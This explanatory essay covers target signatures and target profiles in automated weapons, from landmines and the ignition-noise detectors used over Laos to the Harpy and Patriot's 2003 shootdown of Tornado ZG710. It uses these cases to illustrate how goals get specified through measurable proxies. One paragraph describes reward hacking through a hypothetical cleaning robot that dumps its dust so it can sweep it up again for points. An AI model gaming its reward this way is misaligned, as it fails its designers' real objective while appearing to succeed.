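# Target signatures in automated weapons and what they show about specifying goals by observable features

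## What is a target signature, and why does it stand in for the target?

A target signature is a measurable physical trace that a target produces, such as the heat of an engine, the sound of a propeller, the radio noise of an ignition system or the pressure of a wheel on the ground. Militaries have long built weapons and surveillance devices around such traces. A landmine explodes under a certain pressure, some torpedoes respond to a certain sound, and some missiles fly toward a radar transmitter. Their users want to find or hit a target such as a tank or a submarine, but the devices can detect only the trace. The target and the trace usually occur together, but sometimes a device responds to something else that produces the trace, or misses a target that doesn't produce it.

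People who train AI systems face a version of this problem, since they too have to substitute something measurable for what they want. How similar the two problems are depends on how sensing devices work.

A target's signature always depends on its surroundings. *Target Signature*, a text for people who work with thermal cameras, defines signatures as the features of size, wave band and intensity that distinguish a target from the background. The same warm engine stands out in a cold field but much less on a road that has been in the sun all day.

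### From sensor to force

Most weapons need no target signature. In *Target profiles* (2019), Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that presses for public scrutiny of weapons, distinguishes weapons that apply force to a "where and when" from those that apply it to a "what".

An artillery shell is a "where and when" weapon. A commander believes that the enemy is at a certain spot, chooses when to strike it, and fires. The shell carries no description of the enemy, and the target can be anything that has a location. The intelligence may be bad or the gun may misfire, but a person decided where and when to use force.

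With a naval mine or an automatic missile-defence gun, the commander instead decides on an area, a period of time and a description of what to strike. Moyes divides what follows into three stages. A sensor produces data about the surroundings, an analysis stage compares the data with conditions that the designers fixed beforehand, and the weapon applies force at that place and moment if they match. No person looks at the data before the weapon applies force. In an intermediate case, an operator picks out a particular radar signal and a missile then follows it. Nobody knows in advance exactly where the missile will strike, but a person has chosen the object.

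In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari similarly writes that the operator usually chooses a category and the machine finds an instance of it. The best-known of Sari's examples is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the United States Navy has used since 1980 against incoming threats from the air.

None of this requires artificial intelligence. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (International Committee of the Red Cross [ICRC], 2025) defines autonomous weapons by the same chain and counts mines as "unsophisticated" examples. A later edition, ICRC (2026), explains that, as a result, the person in charge cannot determine in advance what the weapon will strike.

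### Two overlapping sets

The fixed conditions in the analysis stage make up the target profile, the set of sensor conditions under which a system treats something as a target. The designer chooses the profile by deciding which readings will count, whereas the signature is a fact about the target. Both differ from the intended target set, which is whatever the designers or users want the system to select.

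The designer starts from a human idea, such as "enemy tank", and has to express it as a target profile, using quantities the sensor can measure. These quantities serve as a proxy for the thing that matters. In *Target profiles and labels*, a recorded discussion, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) point out that the machine then compares readings from the real world with this already simplified pattern. Its calculation is therefore two steps away from the original idea.

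Moyes draws the result as two overlapping circles. One contains everything the users want to hit, and the other contains everything that would match the profile. Where they overlap, the weapon does what its users intended. The rest of the profile circle contains the false alarms, cases where something matches the profile but no intended target is present. The rest of the first circle contains the misses, cases where an intended target is present but doesn't match the profile.

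| | Reading matches the profile | Reading does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended target present** | Hit | Miss |
| **No intended target present** | False alarm | Correct non-response |

A machine can register a hit and a false alarm in exactly the same way. They differ only in whether they match what somebody wanted, which is why Moyes calls the profile "always only an approximation of intent".

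How much the errors matter depends heavily on where people use the weapon. Moyes considers a weapon that detects the heat of vehicle engines in general, fired by a commander who wants to destroy armoured vehicles. If it strikes once and is equally likely to hit any vehicle in the area, the chance that it hits a military vehicle is *m* / (*m* + *c*), where *m* is the number of military vehicles and *c* the number of civilian ones. With ten military vehicles and no civilian ones, the chance is 1. With thirty civilian cars also in the area, it falls to one in four, even though the sensor and the profile are the same.

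The risk of a false alarm grows with repeated encounters. If each encounter with a harmless object has a probability *p* of causing a false alarm, and the encounters are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in *n* encounters is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 1 percent chance and a hundred encounters, that is about 63 percent. A device that looks reliable in a single trial can be nearly certain to go wrong if it lies in the ground for years. Article 36, in *Autonomy in weapons systems* (2019), distinguishes uncertainty about where and when force will occur from uncertainty about what will set it off. Using a device for a short time in a small area limits both, but it does not improve the profile.

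### What ten kilograms stands for

The pressure mine is the simplest complete example, because every step is mechanical. A plate is the sensor, the compression of a spring is the analysis, and the explosion is the force. Moyes uses round figures of 10 kg for the threshold of a mine meant for people and 150 kg for one meant for vehicles. Each mine measures only weight, so "more than 10 kg" stands for "enemy soldier" in the first and "more than 150 kg" stands for "enemy vehicle" in the second.

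A soldier presses on the ground with more than 10 kg, but so do a farmer, a child, a goat and a cart. Everything that matches the 150 kg profile also matches the 10 kg one, but the higher threshold excludes people on foot and most animals. It still includes tractors and village buses. No threshold can fix this, because a loaded bus and an army truck can weigh the same, so weight does not distinguish civilian from military.

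Even telling vehicles from people turned out to be harder than a weight threshold suggests. Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* (2002) reports that experts at an ICRC seminar recommended a minimum threshold of 150 kg for pressure-activated vehicle mines, or else a design that required pressure over a significant area. But the British group Landmine Action had research from Loughborough University showing that people running, skipping or getting down from a truck could exert forces far above the equivalent of 150 kg. A press report that Moyes cites used the example of a skipping child.

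A plate registers force, and a body landing on it pushes harder than one standing on it. The plate therefore relies on two proxies, force for weight and weight for "vehicle". The skipping child lands with more force than her weight alone would exert, so the first proxy fails, and it would fail even if every vehicle were heavy and every person light.

Many mines also had thresholds well below 150 kg. Minor and colleagues give 30 or 50 kg or more as the usual threshold for vehicle mines, and an adult standing still weighs more than that. Human Rights Watch listed Brazil and Bulgaria among countries reported to hold vehicle mines that could be set off by less than 150 kg.

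This caused some disagreement over how to classify such weapons. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty covers mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", and "designed" can refer to what the makers intended or to what the device does. Britain judged a mine by what it does in at least one case: The Independent reported that a roadside anti-tank mine had been moved into the anti-personnel class because a person could set it off. Italy and Germany held the same air-dropped vehicle mine, and Human Rights Watch found that Italy had classed it as anti-personnel while Germany apparently had not. The classification mattered because vehicle mines had become a greater threat to civilians than anti-personnel mines in some countries, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2014), which also noted that many people still viewed them as a marginal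 issue.

Diplomats have since begun to debate profiles directly. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks for a ban on profiles that represent people. But the conference that might have opened treaty talks ended without a mandate, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### Why a narrower profile costs something

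If the profile matches too many things, a designer can tighten it by raising the threshold or requiring another feature before the weapon responds. Either change can only remove things from the set that matches. Some of these will be unwanted, but others may be intended targets that gave a weak or unusual reading, and each of these becomes a miss. Tightening adds no misses only if every intended target passes the stricter test every time, including in the cold, under mud, or with the engine idling.

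To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a heat sensor responds to 90 of every 100 armoured vehicles and 10 of every 100 other objects. Suppose a sound sensor has the same rates, and the two sensors make their errors independently.

| Rule | Armoured vehicles detected, per 100 | Other objects that match, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Heat alone | 90 | 10 |
| Heat and sound together | 81 | 1 |
| Either heat or sound | 99 | 19 |

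Requiring both readings cuts false alarms to a tenth but nearly doubles the misses, from 10 to 19. Accepting either reading reduces misses but increases false alarms. The table's figures also depend on the two readings being independent, but a civilian lorry is hot and loud for the same reason a tank is, so the second sensor would weed out fewer lorries than the table shows.

Moyes points out that very narrow profiles have few uses and tend to miss targets, while crude ones need stricter control over where people use them. A weapon tuned to the recorded sound of one enemy ship would be an extreme case of a narrow profile. Hardly anything else would set it off, but it would presumably be of little use against an unrecorded ship, or against the same ship with a new propeller.

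Engineers could calculate this tradeoff by the late 1940s. Fehlner, writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, credits two papers by J. I. Marcum, from 1947 and 1948, with the definitive treatment of how radar detects steady echoes. Marcum expressed the probability of detection as a function of the echo's strength relative to the noise. The same calculation includes the probability of a false alarm, so an engineer who wants more detections from a given signal has to accept more false alarms. Moving the detection threshold only trades one error for the other. Reducing both requires a better signal or a sensor that separates targets from non-targets more cleanly.

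Where to put the threshold therefore depends partly on which error is worse. In *Better Decisions through Science*, the psychologists John Swets and Robyn Dawes and the legal scholar John Monahan discuss the same choice for medical and industrial tests. They consider a method useful if it detects true cases without an unreasonable number of false alarms. The number that is reasonable will differ a lot between a ship under missile attack, where one miss may sink it, and a mine under a road that villagers use.

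### Why designers settled for one feature

A single trace can look like a poor bargain after all this. It had practical attractions, though, and they were large ones.

Heat, sound, pressure and radio noise can be detected without daylight. Sound and radio noise also partly pass through foliage that hides a truck from view. These traces are hard to eliminate, because a moving truck has to run its engine and press on the road.

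Comparing one quantity with a threshold is also quick and needs little equipment. A spring can do it without electronics. Recognising a truck the way a person does would have required a machine that could interpret images, which the designers of the older systems did not have. Because the parts were simple, an army could make a device in large numbers and leave it unattended. For missile defence, speed alone might have been enough reason to use a threshold. Sari notes that Phalanx needs no operator input at any stage, from searching for a target to checking whether it has been destroyed.

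Moyes adds that the chain itself gives a military advantage, because a commander can use such a weapon against something whose location is unknown or that has not arrived yet. An artillery crew can do that only by guessing.

The designers could also rely on the surroundings to limit what the weapon would encounter. In the discussion with Minor and colleagues, Moyes calls the profile a "bundle of assumptions about the outside world", which seems the best explanation of how so crude a description could have been good enough. Engine heat distinguishes a vehicle from a forest, but identifying it as an enemy vehicle depends on the belief that only the enemy drives there, which the sensor can't confirm. According to the ICRC, militaries today mostly use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, in places where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. Mines are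 the major exception, and the assumption has failed most often with them, because a minefield stays in place after the army has left and the farmers have come back.

### The corresponding terms for learning systems

AI researchers have terms for a similar substitution. A reward function is the rule that scores a learning system's behaviour, and training pushes the system to maximise that score. The true objective is what the designers want from the system. Suppose a household robot earns a point for every gram of dust it picks up, because its owner wants clean floors and dust is easy to weigh. If training leads the robot to empty its bin onto the carpet and sweep up the same dust again, the score rises but the floor is no cleaner. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means gaining high reward in a way that fails the true objective.

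## What did the ignition-noise detectors used in Laos actually detect?

In 1971 the United States Air Force tested a sensor that responded to the radio noise of petrol engines, and compared its responses with those of other sensors on the same roads. The noise was a proxy for enemy supply trucks, and the results give a rough idea of how often one was present without the other.

### The campaign against trucks

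The trucks were on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and tracks through southern Laos that carried North Vietnamese troops and supplies toward South Vietnam. American aircraft had been attacking traffic in that part of Laos since December 1964. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* describes airmen chasing trucks one by one because their orders kept them from striking the sources of supply in North Vietnam.

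The effort became systematic in 1968, as President Johnson first limited and then ended the bombing of the North. In *The War against Trucks*, an official Air Force history, Nalty (2005) counts seven successive operations against the trail between the autumn of 1968 and the spring of 1972, all named Commando Hunt. Nalty concludes that they only inconvenienced the enemy, partly because the jungle hid so much. In late 1967 columns of trucks had driven through the night with their headlights on, but a year later the Air Force expected them to travel without lights and under the trees.

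One of the two systems used to find trucks was a field of ground sensors, under a programme called Igloo White. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White* puts the number dropped in Laos at over 20,000, including some that detected vibration in the soil and some with microphones. Planners laid the sensors in strings along the roads. Aircraft overhead relayed the signals to a computer centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where a unit called Task Force Alpha interpreted them.

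The other system was the AC-130 gunship, a converted cargo plane that circled its target at night and fired from its left side. Its crew had a night-viewing telescope and an infrared detector, but cloud and foliage could block both. Cole (1971), in *Fixed Wing Gunships in SEA*, an Air Force history written during the war, reports that the engineers planning a better gunship wanted sensors that worked in those conditions. Ignition noise suited both this need and their wish to find trucks by "a different target signature", one that the enemy did not know the Americans could detect.

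### Why a petrol engine gives off radio noise

The ignition-noise detectors used in Laos picked up radio noise from the ignition systems of petrol trucks. To make the spark that lights the fuel, a coil builds up a high voltage until current jumps across the gap in the spark plug. This sudden current sends out a short burst of radio waves, with the ignition leads acting as an aerial. The burst covers a wide band of frequencies, so a radio tuned to something else can pick it up. Drivers of old cars may know it as a ticking on the radio that speeds up with the engine. Wrapping the leads in metal, known as shielding, can contain most of the noise, so the detectors relied on trucks without shielding.

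A diesel engine ignites its fuel by compressing air until it is hot enough, so it has no spark plugs and doesn't produce the regular train of radio pulses that a running petrol engine does. Silicon Chip's *Electronic Diesel Engine Management* (1995) gives compression ratios of 14:1 to 24:1 for high-speed diesels, against 7:1 to 10:1 for petrol engines. A petrol truck with its engine off produces no pulses either. Lightning is a spark that can be kilometres long, and it produces far larger radio pulses.

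Most of what went wrong therefore follows from the physics alone. An ignition-noise detector should miss diesels and parked trucks, and should respond to storms and other sources of short radio pulses.

### Black Crow and its crew

Black Crow, the ignition detector on the AC-130, tracked vehicles by the electrical impulses of their spark plugs, according to a caption in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Spectre Gunships*.

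The sources disagree about when the detector entered service. Nalty places it on the first four production AC-130As, which were flying over Laos by the end of 1968. Cole's equipment lists for April 1970 show it only on one experimental gunship, nicknamed Surprise Package, with the standard aircraft due to receive it that December. Cole's account is probably right because it is contemporary and also records that Surprise Package left the United States late, in November 1969, partly so that engineers could fit the detector.

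Black Crow worked well as a detector. It picked up trucks through haze, rain, cloud and jungle canopy, when the crew's other sensors were useless. During the 1969–70 dry season it made about 65 percent of Surprise Package's detections. According to Cole, the share of targets that Black Crow found first rose to between 70 and 80 percent in the second half of the aircraft's evaluation, depending on the operator's skill. Cole writes that its two main limits were that it could detect a truck only while the engine was running and that it was "only marginally effective" against diesels.

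Crews hardly ever aimed the guns with it. The squadron's figures for November 1970 to April 1971 show how they divided the work:

| Sensor | Share of first sightings | Share of firing |
|---|---|---|
| Black Crow | 60% | 0.3% |
| Night telescope or low-light television | 11% | 36% |
| Infrared | 29% | 64% |

In a typical attack, the Black Crow operator noticed a signal and told the others where to look. The infrared or television operator then searched for a truck there, and the sensor operators advised on which target to attack. The navigator worked out the aircraft's position, and the pilot flew the circle and tracked the gunsight. Nearly every Black Crow signal therefore led to a closer look before any attack, a step that mines lack, and a false alarm took up some of the crew's time.

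Cloud sometimes prevented the second look. On several occasions the crew of Surprise Package fired using Black Crow alone, and they reported that the target's signal then disappeared from the scope. Perhaps the shells had wrecked the truck. But a driver who heard shells landing and switched off the engine would have produced the same result. Cole notes that nobody recorded any strike results for these attacks, and that crews preferred the infrared and television sensors because a video recorder connected to them could show what had happened. (The Air Force's counts of destroyed trucks raised similar doubts.)

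### Radars and beacons

Nalty reports that signals from ground radars tended to interfere with Black Crow. Trucks gave off radio pulses, and radars often do too, so the interference is easy to understand. The sensor head was on the left side of the aeroplane, and pilots tried where possible to keep the fuselage between it and any nearby radar. This would also have blocked signals from trucks in the same direction.

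Nalty treats the radars as a nuisance, but Cole lists them with trucks among the things that Black Crow "found and tracked". Cole also names the Black Crow operator as one of the crew members who might detect the launch of a surface-to-air missile. Both accounts can be correct, because a crew worried about missiles would welcome the same radar signal that a crew looking for trucks would count as a false alarm.

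The Air Force also used Black Crow to locate allied troops on the ground, who could carry a small radio beacon that the gunship received through the same equipment. The crew aimed at a point some distance from the beacon, using the bearing and range contained in its signal. On 2 June 1971 an AC-130 flying above solid cloud supported a position in northern Laos this way. The beacon sent a code that a decoder on board displayed. A truck's ignition sent no code, so the operator could reliably tell the two signals apart.

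### The trial of 1971

The Air Force also built an ignition detector for the ground sensor network, called EDET III (for "engine detection"). *Sensors, Sensor-Related Devices and Special Uses*, a chapter of a 1971 Air Force history, describes its trial. Technicians put the electronics into the case of an existing microphone designed to hang from treetops, so it could only be used where there was enough jungle to catch it. But earlier tests in Florida had shown that the detector's range dropped quickly as the jungle got denser.

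Between 27 March and 3 June 1971, Task Force Alpha placed 44 EDET III ignition detectors over strings of vibration and sound sensors that it already considered reliable. It could then check each detector's responses against the older sensors' readings.

None of these sensors could start an attack. A response from EDET III appeared on a display console in Thailand, where someone had to interpret it. According to Project CHECO (2020), an online copy of one of the Air Force's wartime histories, targets came from a mix of sources, including visual reconnaissance and photo analysis. Task Force Alpha proposed them daily to Seventh Air Force, which assigned the aircraft. This process could be shorter in bad weather. Under a scheme called Commando Bolt, orbiting aircraft attacked at preset points along a sensor string as trucks passed, but people still directed them there.

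The trial produced three figures:

- About 80 percent of the activations matched sequences from the older vibration and sound sensors.
- A further 12 percent were sequences that EDET III missed, and the chapter takes these to be diesel vehicles.
- The remaining 8 percent were false alarms, which it puts down to weather and lightning.

These figures are in different units, so they are not shares of a single total. An activation is one response by one sensor. A sequence is a run of activations along a string that an analyst reads as traffic moving down the road. In a different test described in the chapter, from January 1970, navigators in light aircraft read two strings of older sensors directly and logged 402 activations, which made up 31 sequences. Airmen looked at the road for 15 of those sequences and saw 31 trucks. A sequence therefore contained about thirteen activations on average,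 and the sequences that were checked corresponded to about two trucks each.

A sequence that EDET III missed contains no EDET III activation, so missed sequences can't be a percentage of the activations. The three figures add up to 100 only if everything that either kind of sensor detected was pooled and counted in one unit. That is the most natural reading, but the chapter gives neither the unit nor the raw counts, so the percentages are best treated as approximate.

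The trial also judged EDET III against the older strings, which were independent of it but made errors of their own. *Sensors, Sensor-Related Devices and Special Uses* states that lightning caused far fewer false alarms in EDET III than in the vibration and sound sensors, so a storm that set off both could have passed as a match. Analysts would have caught some of these cases, because a storm is unlikely to trigger a string in the order that a truck does. Still, the 80 percent measures agreement between sensors. To find out how often EDET III was right, someone would have had to watch the road, as the airmen did for 15 sequences in 1970.

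### The diesel gap

A footnote in the chapter states that EDET III could not detect diesel vehicles. If the vibration sensors reported a vehicle and EDET III missed it, the vehicle was presumably a diesel. The chapter describes this as an "indirect capability" to tell one kind of engine from another. In May 1971 Task Force Alpha recommended using EDET III with other sensors to find tanks, tractors and other special vehicles.

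The inference works only if diesels are the main reason for silence. A petrol truck would also have gone undetected if it was too far away or behind dense jungle, if its ignition was shielded, or if the detector had broken when it landed. An analyst who read every silence as a diesel would have counted these trucks as diesels too, so frequent failures of EDET III would have made tanks seem more numerous. The chapter doesn't describe any independent check on the 12 percent, so it is unclear how many of them had diesel engines.

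In mid-1971 Task Force Alpha reported that the enemy was using more diesel-powered tracked vehicles and heavy towing vehicles in Laos, including tanks and bulldozers. It listed as a significant deficiency that it could not distinguish them from vehicles with petrol engines. An ignition detector working alone would have missed some of the most valuable vehicles on the trail, and more of them each year.

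The Air Force was still preparing by mid-August to negotiate for 400 of the detectors, though Task Force Alpha had wanted about 826 for the following dry season. The first were to arrive by February 1972, eight months after the trial ended. The share of diesels might by then have been quite different from what it was in the spring of 1971.

### An engine, but whose?

Even when a petrol engine was running below, the Americans had to infer from its location that it belonged to the enemy. Nalty reports that few inhabited villages survived near the trail, and in the eastern sector, where most of the traffic ran, pilots had considerable freedom to attack. On most main roads there, they did not need a forward air controller, an airman who finds targets and directs strikes on them. Farther west, where strikes were more likely to hit friendly troops or villagers, the rules normally required one.

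A mistake about the place could therefore be as serious as a mistake about the target. In July 1971 the crew of an AC-130 mistakenly reported that they were over a part of Cambodia where aircraft could attack freely, received permission to fire, and killed nine Lao fishermen. Nalty doesn't mention which sensor had found the fishermen, but even a perfect engine detector would not have helped, because the permission depended on where the crew thought they were.

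In August 1971 the Saigon office of the agency responsible for Igloo White asked whether EDET III could monitor the increased motorised boat traffic in the Mekong Delta, in South Vietnam. Washington answered that it could, if the boats' engines ran fast enough. That answer covered only the detection of engines. Location would have been much weaker evidence of an enemy target in the delta than in Laos, because many people lived and traded on the water. EDET III would have responded to a fishing boat with a petrol engine in the same way as to a boat carrying ammunition.

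### The same detector under different conditions

The trial figures are for EDET III on particular roads in particular weeks. An example shows how much depends on those conditions, though it is only an illustration and takes the figures at face value. Of 100 events, both kinds of sensor detect 80, EDET III misses 12, and 8 are lightning. Assume also that the 80 are all petrol vehicles and the 12 all diesels.

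EDET III then gives 88 alarms, of which 80, or 91 percent, are right. It detects 80 of the 92 vehicles on the road, or 87 percent.

If traffic fell to a tenth but the storms continued as before, on average 9.2 vehicles would pass and EDET III would catch 8 of them, which is still 87 percent. Lightning would still cause 8 false alarms, so only 8 of the 16 alarms would be right. If *V* vehicles pass, the detector catches a fraction *h* of them, and *F* false alarms occur in the same period, the share of alarms that are right is *Vh* / (*Vh* + *F*). This share depends on how common the target is (the base rate) as well as on the detector.

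Suppose instead that traffic stays the same but half the vehicles are diesels. EDET III detects the 46 petrol vehicles and misses the 46 diesels.

| Conditions | Vehicles | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Vehicles caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the trial | 92 | 80 | 8 | 91% | 87% |
| One tenth of the traffic | 9.2 | 8 | 8 | 50% | 87% |
| Half the vehicles are diesels | 92 | 46 | 8 | 85% | 50% |
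| Both changes | 9.2 | 4.6 | 8 | 37% | 50% |

The detector is the same in all four rows. If someone tested it under the conditions in the first row and then relied on it under those in the last, nearly two in three alarms would be false and half the vehicles would go undetected.

Operators would have noticed some of these changes much more easily than others. When traffic drops, the false alarms become obvious because crews keep going to look and finding nothing. When diesels replace petrol trucks, the share of correct alarms falls only from 91 to 85 percent, but the share of vehicles missed rises from about one in eight to one in two. An operator who checked only the alarms would think the detector was working about as well as before. Only another sensor or a person beside the road could reveal the missed vehicles.

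Traffic on the trail did vary enough to matter. Cole describes it as heavy in the dry season, from about October to April, and much lighter in the rains. About half of the trial took place before the dry-season campaign ended on 30 April 1971, and the rest as the rains arrived, probably with fewer trucks and more lightning. The figure of 8 percent false alarms averages the two periods, so an analyst who relied on it would probably have trusted the alarms too little in early April and too much in late May.

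## What happens when radar emissions or a flight path stand for an enemy?

A radar finds objects by sending out radio waves and listening for the echoes. An echo returns far weaker than the wave that reached the object, so a receiver on the object can often detect the radar before the radar can detect the object. If the receiver can also tell where the waves are coming from, it can steer a missile to the transmitter. Such a missile is called an anti-radiation missile.

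The radio noise from a truck's ignition was a by-product, and shielding could contain most of it. But a radar has to transmit to detect anything, so its crew can stop the signal only by switching the radar off.

When an operator fires such a missile at a radar that has already been located, the receiver only improves the aim. Sari contrasts this with the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that searches for radars itself. It is a small uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area and destroys itself by diving into a target. The Harpy compares the transmissions it receives with a stored library of signals from known enemy air-defence radars, and attacks a match without further human confirmation.

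Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, trace the Harpy to the 1980s and 1990s, when Israel wanted a weapon against mobile radars. The person who launches it chooses the area, and the weapon picks the radar within it. Bode and Watts add that outsiders can't verify how armies operate the Harpy. A later relative, the Harop, carries a camera so that an operator can look at the target before authorising an attack.

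Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares weapons like the Harpy to airborne mines. Sari thinks the comparison overlooks a crucial difference, since the Harpy searches for targets while a mine waits for them. That is true, but searching probably makes false alarms more likely, because a weapon that flies around will encounter more transmitters than one that stays in place.

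### What a matching signal leaves out

Sari places the Harpy at the conservative end of automation because it confirms its target by the hostile emission, "the very feature that defines the category". Some newer weapons recognise targets by features that software has learned from examples, and their reliability depends on how well those features correspond to the legally relevant ones.

A weapon's receiver can measure only the radar emission, and matching it to a library of known signals identifies, at best, the type of radar that is transmitting. The people who compiled the library classified that type as hostile, which meant assuming that only the enemy uses it in that area. If both sides bought the same model, or one side captured some of the other's, the signal might no longer show whose radar it is.

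The library is better at identifying what a radar is for. Airports, weather services and merchant ships all use radar, so a weapon that attacked any radar transmission would target them too. Restricting the library to air-defence signals should exclude most of these. The ICRC counts military radars among "military objectives by nature", along with tanks and warships, because their contribution to the fighting varies little with circumstances. By contrast, a civilian vehicle borrowed by an army is a lawful target only while it is carrying soldiers to the front. By this standard, a radar signal is a much better signature than engine noise.

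The signal carries no information about whether the radar stands beside an empty field or a block of flats. The law of armed conflict prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, so somebody has to estimate who is nearby. The ICRC holds that the user must make this assessment before activating the weapon, for every strike that could occur in the area while the weapon is operating.

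Sari argues that nobody can complete the assessment that early, because the harm depends on the surroundings of the actual target and the weapon has not yet selected one. He sees three ways around this:

- The weapon could send information back to a person, who would slow the attack down.
- Software could make the judgement, but current systems lack the sophistication.
- The weapon could break off whenever it detected a risk to civilians, which would severely limit its usefulness.

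A weapon that receives only radio waves could not do the last of these, because it cannot detect the people or the flats. Its user would have to rely on knowing the area. The disagreement between Sari and the ICRC matters a great deal in a city but hardly at all in an empty desert, where a strike on any enemy radar would probably be acceptable.

### The loss of Tornado ZG710

Conversely, the crew of an air-defence radar must recognise an anti-radiation missile in time to shoot it down, so their system needs a target profile for such missiles. In 2003 a Royal Air Force jet matched the profile in one such system.

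Patriot is an American system of ground radar and interceptor missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, its role in the Iraq war was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. On the night of 22 March 2003, ZG710 was the second of a pair of Tornados returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend when a US Army Patriot battery, which was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, picked it up on radar. A symbol on the battery's display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly toward it. The battery sent a radio query asking the object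 to identify itself and got no answer. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired a missile that killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile based on its flight profile and other characteristics, including the missing reply. The programmed criteria were "very broad" because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them as it started its descent.

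McCarthy's MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), suggests that the criteria were so wide because the Army stations Patriot units around the world and the system has to recognise missiles with very different flight characteristics. A profile that covers all of them is also more likely to cover a jet coming in to land.

The crew had followed the rules of engagement for self-defence, but the board judged those rules not robust enough to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister reporting the findings to Parliament, said the gap in the rules concerned friendly aircraft without working identification equipment.

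### What a missing reply was worth

In an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a ground station or aircraft sends a query, and a device on the aircraft being queried replies automatically with a code.

Including the lack of a reply in the profile is sensible. Most ways of tightening a profile miss some real targets, but this test misses almost none because an enemy missile should never give the right reply. It also excludes every friendly aircraft whose equipment works.

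ZG710's IFF equipment had a fault. The ground crew had tested it successfully before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the proper times. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had responded to any query during the mission. The board thought the most likely cause was a power failure, and some power failures might not show up in the cockpit. The RAF had procedures for flying without IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew their IFF had failed.

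Coalition aircraft in Iraq used both an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery could query Mode 4 but had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, and the board concluded that the missing codes had made the accident more likely. It's unclear how much Mode 1 would have helped, since a power failure could have disabled both modes.

In general, a missing reply to a Mode 4 query was also weak evidence of an enemy. The Defense Science Board reported that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, and the Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. It estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units in the region had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft.

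If two million independent observations each had a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a shot at a friendly aircraft, the formula for repeated encounters gives a probability of about 86 percent for at least one such shot. Real observations are not independent, because a broken IFF set stays broken for the whole flight and several batteries may observe the same aircraft. The true number of separate chances was smaller, but still large enough for very rare failures to matter.

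Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, which it had classified as a ballistic missile, and the pilot died. Two of Patriot's eleven engagements were therefore against friendly aircraft. It had engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, so someone who checked only for missed threats would have found no errors.

### "Autonomous", with a crew

The Ministry of Defence's summary lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the contributory factors. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was working cut off from the wider network. Patriot was not acting as an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense, because a crew decided to fire.

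The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had proper voice and data links, so they lacked the fullest available picture of the aircraft around them. The board thought they would probably have been more likely to recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft whose IFF wasn't working if they had had a better picture. The Defense Science Board found that the problem was wider, and wrote that a Patriot battery on the battlefield "can be very much alone".

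The crew made the decision, but they relied almost entirely on information from the machine. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training had covered generic threats more than Iraqi ones, and had not focused on identifying false alarms. The Defense Science Board described the operating protocol as "largely automatic".

The gunship crews over Laos could check an ignition signal with a different kind of sensor. The Patriot crew had only the IFF query, and a failed query was already one of the criteria for classifying the object as a missile. People in the chain add little protection if they have no independent information.

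The American think tank CNAS (2017) attributes the two shootings to a complex mix of human and machine failures. "Failure" is a slightly odd word for the battery's role in the Tornado shooting, because the crew obeyed their rules and the aircraft met the computer's criteria. The only equipment the board found faulty was on the aircraft.

### What tighter criteria would have cost

The board thought Patriot should have used "much tauter" criteria that reflected what the coalition knew about Iraqi missiles. But an anti-radiation missile that got through might have destroyed the radar and killed people near it, leaving the troops Patriot protected exposed to ballistic missiles.

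But the tightening the board asked for carried fairly little risk. The worldwide profile in effect combined many smaller ones, each covering a type of missile. Removing a type that Iraq did not have would reduce false alarms, and it would cause the system to miss a real missile only if the intelligence was wrong, for instance because Iraq had secretly bought a missile or because its crews used a known one in an unusual way.

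Let *p* be the probability that the broad profile leads to the loss of a friendly aircraft that the narrow one would have spared, and *q* the probability that the narrow profile lets through a missile that the broad one would have caught. If *A* is the harm from losing the aircraft and *M* the harm from missing the missile, narrowing is worthwhile when *pA* is greater than *qM*. If a missed missile is ten times as bad as a lost aircraft, *p* has to be more than ten times *q*. The Ministry of Defence's summary gives no estimate of either probability. With so many friendly flights and a threat that the coalition believed it knew, the board's preference for the narrow profile seems reasonable, though the board had hindsight that Patriot's programmers lacked.

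It's less certain that tighter criteria would have saved this particular aircraft. The board was more definite about some changes than others:

| Change | The board's view of its effect |
|---|---|
| The Tornado answers the Mode 4 query | Would have prevented the classification and the shot |
| The crew delays firing | Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft |
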